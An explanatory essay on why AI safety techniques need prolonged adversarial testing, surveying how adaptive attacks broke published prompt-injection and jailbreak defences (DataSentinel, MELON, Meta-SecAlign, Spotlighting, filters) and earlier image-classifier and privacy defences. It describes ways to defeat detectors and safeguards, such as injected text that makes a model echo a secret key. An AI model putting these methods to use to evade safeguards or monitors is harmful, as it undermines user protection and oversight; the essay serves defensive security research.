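# Prolonged adversarial testing before relying on new AI safety techniques

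## What does it mean to attack a safety technique before relying on it?

Adversarial testing means checking a system by trying to make it fail. Engineers have long tested locks, ciphers and computer networks this way, and AI developers now do the same with safety techniques, which are methods meant to make an AI system behave safely or to detect when it does not. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, screening a chatbot's answers with a filter, and auditing a model for goals it may be concealing. The people who invent a new technique usually report their own test results, which often look excellent. How long and how hard should other people attack the technique before anything important depends on it?

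Meta-SecAlign-8B is a language model trained to disregard instructions that outsiders plant in the web pages, emails and documents it reads. On InjecAgent, a popular benchmark for this kind of attack, two fixed sets of planted instructions worked against it 0% and 1% of the time. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model to attack it. The attacker had no access to the target's internals. It submitted text, received a signal for success or failure, and adjusted. After training, it succeeded on 99% of single attempts. The same method reached 95% against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, where the fixed attacks had failed every time. The target models were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attacker.

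### Using a technique and relying on it

A company can use a safety technique without relying on it. It relies on the technique when a decision depends on the technique working, so that a failure would cause harm that nothing else prevents. Suppose a company puts a filter on a chatbot that can't provide dangerous information. If the filter fails, some users read something offensive. Now suppose the company has a model that could help someone grow a pathogen, and releases it because it expects the filter to catch such requests. The company now relies on the filter, even though the filter is the same and its error rate may be too.

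A weak technique can still be worth using. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences, yet they still recommend detectors as a low-overhead way to block unsophisticated attacks, though only as one of several components. That filter and these detectors are both safeguards, meaning safety techniques that stop users or outsiders from getting harmful output or actions from a model. An audit for concealed goals is a safety technique but not a safeguard in this sense, because the possible opponent is the model itself.

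### The vocabulary of an attack

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. *Adversarial machine learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), the 2025 taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for Google's Gemini models. A user regularly asks Gemini to summarise unread email. The attacker knows this and can send the user an email, but cannot alter the user's request. The attacker wants Gemini to send out private information from the conversation, such as a passport number that the attacker does not know. An attacker who could also edit the assistant's standing instructions would require a separate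 threat model, and a good result against the first attacker would be little evidence of safety against the second.

The email attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads to make it act against its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, someone might extract instructions for a nerve agent by presenting the request as research for a novel. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so the same framing can get help with nerve agents, malware and bank fraud, and people can copy it without the skill needed to find it.

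A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. It may consist of people, such as the more than 500 entrants in an online contest that Nasr and colleagues held, or of programs, such as the attack model that Yin and colleagues trained. Red teams also vary in how much access they have. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access and can inspect the internals. A visitor to a chatbot's website has black-box access and sees only the outputs. Some interfaces fall in between because they also return the probabilities behind each output, which an attacker can use to judge how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

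The attack budget is the hours, queries, computing power and skill that an attacker gets. A small budget can be enough. Shi and colleagues put the cost of building a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day lacks the kind of security that ciphers get from computational difficulty.

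Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its stated goal. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker sends one email to each of ten assistants and one email works, the success rate is 10% by either measure. If the attacker sends ten emails to each assistant and at least one works on every assistant, the rate per target is 100%, although most of the emails may have failed.

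A static test runs a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand, while an adaptive attacker designs or tunes attacks against the particular defence being tested. Checking a spam filter against last year's spam is a static test. A spammer who mails variations of a message to his own account until one reaches the inbox is attacking adaptively.

### The enemy knows the system

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public knowledge. The American mathematician Claude Shannon restated this as "the enemy knows the system". A tester who applies the principle to AI assumes that the attacker knows which filter is running, how its makers trained it and what it looks for. This is realistic, because developers publish their methods, employees change jobs, and a patient outsider can infer a good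 deal from which inputs a system blocks. If security depends on keeping the design secret, a leak also forces the defender to start again with a new design, which takes much longer than replacing a key.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) took this principle seriously in *DataSentinel*, which presents a detector for instructions hidden in documents. The detector gives a separate language model a random secret key, tells it to repeat the key, and then shows it the suspect document. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the detector flags the document as containing a hidden instruction that the model obeyed. Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector except the key. They reported that it missed at most 7% of contaminated documents across nine existing attacks, and that it also performed well against three adaptive attacks they designed themselves.

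Three months later, in July 2025, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that the key sits in the same stretch of text as the attacker's words. The design assumed that the model would return the key only if it had followed the detector's instruction. But text in the document could also induce the model to return the key, and the attacker didn't need to know what the key was. The attack required no optimisation and no access to internals. For six of the seven kinds of planted task they tried, the detector caught between 1% and 13% of contaminated inputs. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, which its makers had used to train it. Liu and colleagues had described a strong enough attacker in their threat model, but they had not found that attacker's best move, which a threat model doesn't identify.

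The defender is at a disadvantage because attackers move second. Once a company switches on a filter or publishes a model's weights, attackers can study a target that mostly stays the same. The company can patch, but usually only after an attack has succeeded, and nobody can recall weights from other people's machines. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines static attacks as fixed templates that never observe the deployed defence. A test that uses them reverses the order, because the attackers move first and the defender can see their attacks while building the defence.

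Testing a defence only against attacks that weren't adapted to it can overstate its strength, by amounts that vary widely. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on one type of web-browsing agent protected by the defence SnapGuard succeeded 15.9% of the time before adaptation and 80.6% after it. For another defence, DeAction, the success rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, because the unadapted attacks already worked so well. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard kept the success rate of a fixed jailbreak near zero, but failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

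Google's experience is perhaps the most instructive, because the company ran both tests on its own product. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model. The same prompts succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on examples of such attacks. The team then tuned new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The best of these succeeded 53.6% of the time when delivered through email, which the training had covered, and 94.6% of the time through calendar events, which it had not. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second round.

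Some defenses hold up against adaptive attacks. In the same work, a classifier that compared the model's response with the user's original request, without using the untrusted material, kept the success rates of three adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 to 3% or less. A simple warning against revealing private data kept them to 10.8%, though such a warning may get in the way of users who want to share their data. These results are encouraging, but they come from three automated attacks in a single scenario.

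### Average case and worst case

Shi and colleagues use a battery to distinguish safety from security. Its safety depends on how often it catches fire in ordinary use, and its security depends on how easily someone could deliberately set it on fire from a distance. We can't infer how easy such an attack would be from how often the battery catches fire in ordinary use.

The same gap exists for filters. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests drawn at random and, for simplicity, that each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 50% at about 693 attempts and 95% at about 3,000. A program can easily make 3,000 attempts. One of the automated methods that Shi and colleagues ran on undefended Gemini 2.0 needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 queries to build its best attacks. The attacker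 has to succeed only once, because they can reuse the request that passed or post it on a public forum. The filter's success rate is then close to zero against everyone who copies that request, even though it still stops 99.9% of random harmful requests.

Real attempts are not independent. On AgentDojo, a harder benchmark in which an agent has to complete a whole task for the attacker, Yin and colleagues' attack on GPT-5-nano had a 24% success rate with one try and a 38% rate of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten independent tries would have given about 94%. Some targets evidently resisted every attempt, so repetition helped less than the formula predicts. But attackers can also learn, and after training on a wider range of tasks, the same attacker reached 52% with one try and 75% with ten.

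Limits on retrying also matter. If a provider closes an account after twenty blocked requests and the attacker cannot open another, the attacker has only about a 2% chance of getting anything through the one-in-a-thousand filter. Whether 99.9% is good therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets and whether a success can be reused, which the figure doesn't measure.

An accuracy figure for a defence averages the success rates of some collection of attacks. Anyone who relies on the defence needs to know the highest success rate that any attack within the attacker's budget could achieve, which is why Nasr and colleagues measure a defence by the strongest attacker it can withstand. A test tries only some of those attacks, so the highest success rate it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, which better attackers can raise but not lower.

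### Three meanings of "prolonged"

If tests only raise a lower bound, it seems natural to test for longer. "Longer" can mean more calendar time, more total effort by attackers, or a wider variety of attackers, and a technique can get plenty of one and very little of the others.

Calendar time is the easiest to count and probably the least informative on its own. Time does bring new tools and ideas that a technique's inventors could not have anticipated, but a technique that has been public for five years may have gone unread for all five. An attack that took almost no computing power exposed the flaw in DataSentinel within three months, once somebody had the right idea and a reason to look.

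Total effort is closer to what matters, but a tester who puts it all into one method can stop making progress. Yin and colleagues first attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which rewards the attack model for successful attacks. So few attacks succeeded that the attack model began repeating a few lucky phrasings and stopped exploring. Its single-try success rate averaged 5% over thirteen benchmarks. The team then changed the algorithm so that it kept exploring and gave more weight to rare successes. With the same base model and the same 100 training examples, the average rose to 87%, and training on 300 examples from three kinds of task raised it to 99%. A tester who had kept using the first algorithm could have used much more computing power and would probably still have declared the defence sound.

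That result already partly concerns variety, the third meaning. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with their human contestants on selected defences and scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans collectively succeeded in every case. Several hundred people bring more total effort as well as more points of view, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these explains the difference. Still, the result suggests that a defence may hold up against everything one kind of attacker tries and yet be easy for another to break.

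A developer deciding whether to rely on a new technique has to decide how many months it should be public first, how much effort attackers should spend on it, and how many different kinds of attacker should try to break it.

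## Which published defences failed after they had been accepted?

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly broken defences that peer reviewers had accepted, a prize committee had honoured, or companies were already offering to customers. They usually reported how well each defence worked before and after the attack, and the dates give a rough idea of how long each one lasted.

### Image classifiers

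Most of the early cases concern image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "truck" or "7" to a picture. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker usually computes a gradient, a measure of how the classifier's error would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the error until the label changes. Defenders try either to keep the label correct or to detect and reject altered pictures. A common measure is accuracy under attack, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker may change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.

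In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. The method trains one network with smoothed output probabilities, then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels. The second network might learn, for example, that a certain handwritten digit is 90% likely to be a 7 and 8% likely to be a 1, where the original label was only "7". On one network, the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed such gains to a reduction in the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

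Eight months later, in July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed how to get around the tiny gradients. Distillation defeats an unmodified attack by making the numbers that enter the network's final step very large. Carlini and Wagner scaled these numbers back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. By changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, they got the network to give a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. Distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the weakness, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

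That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation stopped two attacks, including the one from the original evaluation. This doesn't conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding, because Papernot and McDaniel ran existing attacks, while Carlini and Wagner changed one to suit the defence. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that each succeeded on 100% of images. They noted that distillation was then one of the only defences that offered strong security guarantees.

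Some researchers then tried to detect altered pictures instead of labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this approach. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was running. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each detector, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

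Grosse and colleagues built a detector by training a network to put altered pictures into an extra category. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the network with the extra category, and it succeeded every time. The average change to each picture was only about 10% larger.

In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tested the nine that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

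Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which tries to clean a picture before it reaches the classifier, from a claimed 46% under attack to 9%. Xie and colleagues had proposed a defence that resized and padded each picture at random. They measured 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, and dismissed a stronger one, which would have covered more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack over the whole range of random choices and reduced accuracy to zero. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, where their attack succeeded 45% of the time.

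Published defences continued to fail even after defenders began to test their work adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. They got past all thirteen using only well-known attack tools.

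A defence called k-Winners Take All deliberately makes the gradient useless to attackers by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its inventors claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for the defence alone and 50.0% when they combined it with another method. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16% by averaging the gradient over thousands of slightly different copies of each picture. Another defence, The Odds are Odd, was supposed to detect 71.4% of altered pictures. It detected none under Tramèr and colleagues' final attack, so it flagged altered pictures less often than ordinary ones. Hosseini and colleagues had independently found a very similar attack on it in 2019.

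A third defence in the group was so noisy that, when given the same unaltered picture repeatedly, it misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture until the classifier made a mistake. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues told the inventors of every defence about their findings. The inventors of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the remaining one didn't reply.

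A defence counts as "broken" here if an attack showed that its claimed robustness was too high, even if accuracy stayed above zero. Tramèr and colleagues say they reduced most of the thirteen defences to the level of an undefended network, but they allow that some version of the ideas behind them might still improve robustness.

### InstaHide and the Bell Labs Prize

InstaHide is a privacy scheme rather than a defence against adversarial examples, and it is an unusually clear case because a prize committee honoured it after it had been broken. It was meant to let several hospitals, for example, train a shared model on their patients' scans without showing them to one another. InstaHide blends each private picture with several others, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixels. The result looks like coloured noise, but a network can still learn from it. The Princeton team that invented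 InstaHide presented it at ICML in July 2020.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke InstaHide in November 2020, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* InstaHide's inventors had published a challenge of 5,000 encoded pictures made from 100 private ones. The attackers took the absolute value of each pixel, so InstaHide's random flipping of pixel signs gave no protection. They then trained a network to recognise which encoded pictures shared an original, grouped them, and solved for the picture that each group had in common. They recovered nearly identical copies of all 100.

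According to Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, the inventors released the challenge about four months after the scheme became public, and his team solved it within a week. The main attack took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost less than $20 to rent. Another attack exploited a weak random number generator in the inventors' code and cost about $4. His team sent the inventors a draft of its paper on 3 November 2020.

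Nokia, which owns Bell Labs, held the awards ceremony on 3 December. It had named the finalists in June, according to Georgia Tech's *Nokia Announces 2020 Bell Labs Prize Winners*, so InstaHide had reached the final before anyone could try the challenge. InstaHide took second place and $50,000 in a competition with 208 proposals, as Schultz (2020) reports in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*. The committee knew about the attack, according to a correction Carlini added to his post after the inventors told him they had disclosed it. He also recalls that the award's presenter admitted not understanding why InstaHide was secure, but said that "it works nonetheless".

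The inventors replied that they had never meant InstaHide to be as strong as the encryption that protects critical systems. Zhao Song, one of the team, told Schultz that the real question is how quickly someone can break a system and with what results. This argument has some merit, since a scheme that costs an attacker $20 to defeat may still be worth using for data that nobody would pay $20 to see. But if a hospital published encoded scans, only the scheme would protect the patients afterwards. Carlini also objects that the inventors stated this modest aim only after the attack, and not in the original paper.

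The inventors also argued that the attack needed many encodings of each picture and would fail if users released only one. Carlini and colleagues had a separate attack that needs only one encoding. It requires the attacker to know the public pictures that went into the blend, and it sometimes fails, but when it works it recovers the private picture almost perfectly.

### Twelve defences for language models

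Research on language models has largely repeated this history. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported adaptive attacks that broke eight defences against prompt injection. Later that year, in October, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defences, chosen to cover four approaches: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, and hiding a secret from the attacker.

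The team tested each defence in roughly the way its inventors had, and chose whichever of its own attacks seemed most likely to work. All the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. One version used reinforcement learning to train a language model to favour whatever had worked. The model received the methods section of the defence's own paper and made five attempts per session, with feedback after each, over 32 sessions for every target. In another version, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The team also used a gradient-based attack on one defence and ran a human contest with $20,000 in prizes. It checked successful attacks by hand, since an automated attacker can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring program instead of defeating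 the defence.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are very simple prompting defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds optimised wording to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks.

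Defences that train the model did no better. Nasr and colleagues attacked a larger version of Meta-SecAlign, the model family that Yin and colleagues later attacked in *PISmith*. Meta-SecAlign's inventors had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against both Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains it to resist prompt injection.

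Among the filters, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

MELON is one of the defences that depend on attackers not knowing how they work. It runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, the material probably contains a planted instruction, because the user's request can't explain the action in the second run. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew it. MELON can detect a planted instruction only if it has the same effect in both runs, so the informed attacker wrote instructions that took effect only in the first.

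The same work broke DataSentinel, the secret-key detector that Choudhary and colleagues had broken three months earlier. So independent teams using different attacks have confirmed at least two of the twelve failures, those of DataSentinel and Meta-SecAlign.

The headline numbers depend heavily on the underlying model. The 1% figure for Spotlighting came from running it on Meta-SecAlign, which already had its own protection against fixed attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so it barely helped even on the easy test. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which is a real reduction but not a very reassuring one. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't run that experiment. Yin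 and colleagues' results on the related GPT-5-nano make their prediction plausible.

PIGuard did relatively well, but it also kept the assistant from completing many ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the assistant completed 74% of these tasks with no defence and 39% with PIGuard screening its inputs. A filter that stops nearly half of the legitimate work will also stop some attacks, and it isn't clear that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to a false-alarm rate that users could tolerate.

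MELON also looks better when judged by the success rate of individual submissions than by the 95% figure. In the human contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON seems to have made successful attacks much harder to find, which is useful against an attacker who gives up after a few tries. Entrants still produced 69 successful attacks on it across the models in the contest.

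Nasr and colleagues point to similar failures beyond jailbreaks and prompt injections, among methods that try to protect training data or keep hidden triggers out of a model. They also cite six papers from 2024, including one by Łucki and colleagues, on weaknesses in unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

### How long the defences lasted

Each interval in the table runs from publication of the defence to publication of the attack. Where a paper covers many defences, the figures are for one of them.

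| Defence | Sign of acceptance | Broken by | Interval | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | One of the few defences thought to give strong guarantees | Carlini and Wagner, July 2016 | 8 months | Attacks succeed less than 0.5% of the time | 96.4%, then 100% |
| Ten detectors | Seven research papers | Carlini and Wagner, May 2017 | About a year or less | Grosse's detector catches 98.5% of altered digits | Attack succeeds 100% of the time |
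| Seven ICLR defences | Accepted at ICLR 2018 | Athalye and colleagues, February 2018 | Year of the conference | PixelDefend: 46% accuracy | 9% accuracy |
| Thirteen image defences | Accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS | Tramèr and colleagues, February 2020 | Up to about 2 years | k-Winners Take All, combined version: 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| InstaHide | ICML 2020; Bell Labs Prize | Carlini and colleagues, November 2020 | 4 months | No measurable claim | All 100 challenge pictures recovered |
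| DataSentinel | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2025 | Choudhary and colleagues, July 2025 | 3 months | Misses at most 7% of contaminated documents | Misses 87% to 99% for six of seven tasks |
| Spotlighting | Widely known prompting method | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 19 months | Attacks succeed as little as 1% of the time | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Released as a secured model | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 3 months | 2% | 96% |
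| PIGuard | Annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 3 months | 0% for fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% |
| MELON | ICML 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Under a year | 23% for fixed attacks on Llama 3.3 70B | 76%, then 95% with knowledge of the design |

Most of these defences lasted between three months and two years, but how long each lasted depended mostly on when a capable attacker took an interest. Spotlighting had been public for nineteen months when Nasr and colleagues published their attack, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro their search typically needed about 14 queries to find its first success. InstaHide was broken four months after the conference, and one week after its inventors gave people a clear target.

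Peer review doesn't seem to have done much to catch weak defences. Reviewers normally judge whether an idea is interesting and whether the experiments support it, and they rarely have time to build their own attack. Acceptance at a conference is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand attack.

### The defence that kept its claim

Athalye and colleagues could not show that two of the nine ICLR defences were less robust than claimed. One was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, now the standard example of a defence that held up.

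Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average error on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and no pixel may change by more than a fixed limit ε. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the defence. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it by running a strong gradient attack on the current network at each stage of training. The attack therefore adapted as the network improved. A defender who instead trains on adversarial examples collected beforehand gets protection against those examples and perhaps little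 else.

When attackers could change each pixel by up to about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, the defended network kept 47% accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. This was consistent with what Madry and colleagues had claimed. That accuracy is still poor, since a standard network labels about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The claim was also narrow. Other researchers had found the method difficult to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection, and it gave only limited protection against kinds of alteration that the training hadn't covered.

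The other defence that survived was a variant by Na and colleagues, who had claimed even less. They reported 16% accuracy at about half that limit, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Madry's method gets over 70% at that smaller limit. Na and colleagues' claim was accurate because they had run a strong attack themselves and reported the disappointing result, which is much more useful to a developer than a high figure that later proves wrong.

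Several teams tried to improve adversarial training by adding their own defence, but sometimes made it less effective. Thermometer encoding changes how the network represents pixel brightness. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, but a better attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. k-Winners Take All also failed badly when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if the added defence weakens the attack used during training, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

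Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson for language models. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all involved training on attacks, but those attacks did not keep adapting to the model as Madry's did. Madry's full method is harder to apply to text. An attacker can follow the gradient to change a pixel slightly, but in text has to replace one word with another, and the effect is hard to predict. One well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a phrase of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Running such an attack throughout training would take an extremely large amount of computation.

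Another type of defence, used by CaMeL and similar systems, has the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because their attack was certain to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They caution that such systems suit only some tasks and make an assistant noticeably less useful. Even so, this looks like one of the more promising directions, because the protection comes from the system's structure and doesn't require a model to recognise every attack.

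### How typical are these failures?

The published record overstates how often defences fail, because a researcher who spends months failing to break one usually has nothing to publish, and other people may never hear about the attempt. This bias is probably strongest for papers that attack a single defence. If distillation or InstaHide had withstood the attacks on it, there might have been no paper for this section to cite.

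The surveys are better evidence because their authors set rules for which defences to include. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers on detection. Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR defence that met their criteria and reported the two they couldn't break. Tramèr and colleagues say they published results for every defence they initially selected, whatever the outcome.

Samples chosen by these rules can still be biased. Athalye and colleagues excluded two ICLR defences that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to resist only black-box attackers. If we count those three, seven of twelve defences were broken rather than seven of nine, with two intact and three untested. Nasr and colleagues likewise excluded the systems on which their attack was bound to fail.

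Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but we can't use this result to estimate the failure rate among defences in general, because they didn't choose the thirteen at random. If they had, the share of published defences that were breakable would probably be higher than 80%, since at 80% all thirteen would fail only about 5% of the time. They chose defences that each illustrated a particular idea, and sometimes they already doubted the idea. They chose k-Winners Take All partly because its success would have gone against common wisdom, and The Odds are Odd because it rested on what they considered a common misconception. This was a sensible way to choose examples for a tutorial on attacks, which is what they were writing.

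I still expect most of the untested defences to fail, for two reasons that don't depend on how the surveys chose their targets. The attackers mostly used standard tools, so breaking a defence didn't usually take unusual ingenuity. And the failures continued after 2018, when defenders knew about the earlier breaks and had begun to run adaptive attacks themselves.

The record also depends on very few people. Nicholas Carlini helped write every attack paper in the table except the one on DataSentinel. A defence may have no recorded failures only because he and his small group of collaborators have not examined it.

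## Why did the original tests miss the weaknesses?

The inventors of most of these defences attacked their own work before publishing it, and their attacks failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an attack very often fails because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying it, which produces the same result as a strong defence. They compiled a checklist for catching such mistakes, and included each check because it would have revealed the problem in several flawed evaluations they knew of.

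### Gradient masking

An example with a single number shows how a defence such as distillation can hide the gradient, or slope, that an attack follows.

Suppose a classifier computes the score s = 0.46 − x, where x is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It outputs "night" if the score is positive and "day" if it is negative. The pixel has x = 0.44, so the score is 0.02 and the output is "night". An attacker can change x by up to 0.03. The slope of the score is −1, so the attacker knows that raising x will lower the score. At x = 0.47 the score is −0.01, and the output changes to "day".

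Now the defender rounds x to the nearest tenth before classifying it. Every value from 0.35 to just under 0.45 becomes 0.4, which gives a score of 0.06, so the slope is zero across this whole range. An attack that moves x in proportion to the slope therefore leaves it at 0.44 even after a thousand steps, and the tester reports that the defence held. But 0.451 rounds to 0.5, where the score is −0.04, so a change of 0.011 flips the answer. The original classifier needed a change of more than 0.02, so rounding has made this input easier to attack.

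Athalye and colleagues attack such defences by rounding when they compute the answer but ignoring the rounding when they compute the slope. The resulting slope isn't exactly right, but it points in a useful direction. In the example it is −1 again, so an attacker who takes steps of 0.004 moves x to 0.444, 0.448 and 0.452, and the answer flips on the third step.

Real defences have worked in much the same way. One method that Guo and colleagues tested reduces the number of brightness levels in a picture by rounding. Thermometer encoding writes a brightness of 0.66 as 1111110000, and a slightly different brightness usually gives the same digits. Its inventors designed an attack for these codes, and a network protected only by the encoding kept 50% accuracy under it. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the slope, and accuracy fell to zero.

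Randomness can also hide the slope, because a slope computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of a network. Its inventors tested it by taking a single step along one noisy slope. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten slopes at every step, fixed a numerical error, and reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A long chain of computations can also shrink the slope to almost nothing. If each of 100 stages halves the slope, about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left. PixelDefend's inventors dismissed an attack on their whole system partly for this reason.

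### The warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. Four of them appear in the rounding example.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | In the rounding example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can | An attack prepared on an unrounded copy moves x to 0.47 and succeeds, while following the real slope fails |
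| One step beats many steps | More steps should give a better result | Absent, since both fail |
| Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole picture | x stays at 0.44 even if any value is allowed |
| Random search finds what optimisation misses | Optimisation should do better than chance | A third of the values between 0.41 and 0.47 flip the answer |
| Larger changes don't increase success | The smaller changes are still available | Success stays at zero |

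Carlini and colleagues add a check for impossible results. An attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture solid grey, so if a classifier still does better than guessing, the test is flawed. They also recommend comparing attacks picture by picture, since average success rates can hide cases where only the weaker attack worked.

The inventors of thermometer encoding had published one of these warning signs themselves. Their white-box attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 80%, but their black-box attack, which used pictures altered to fool a different network, reduced it to 67%. This suggested that something was wrong with the white-box attack.

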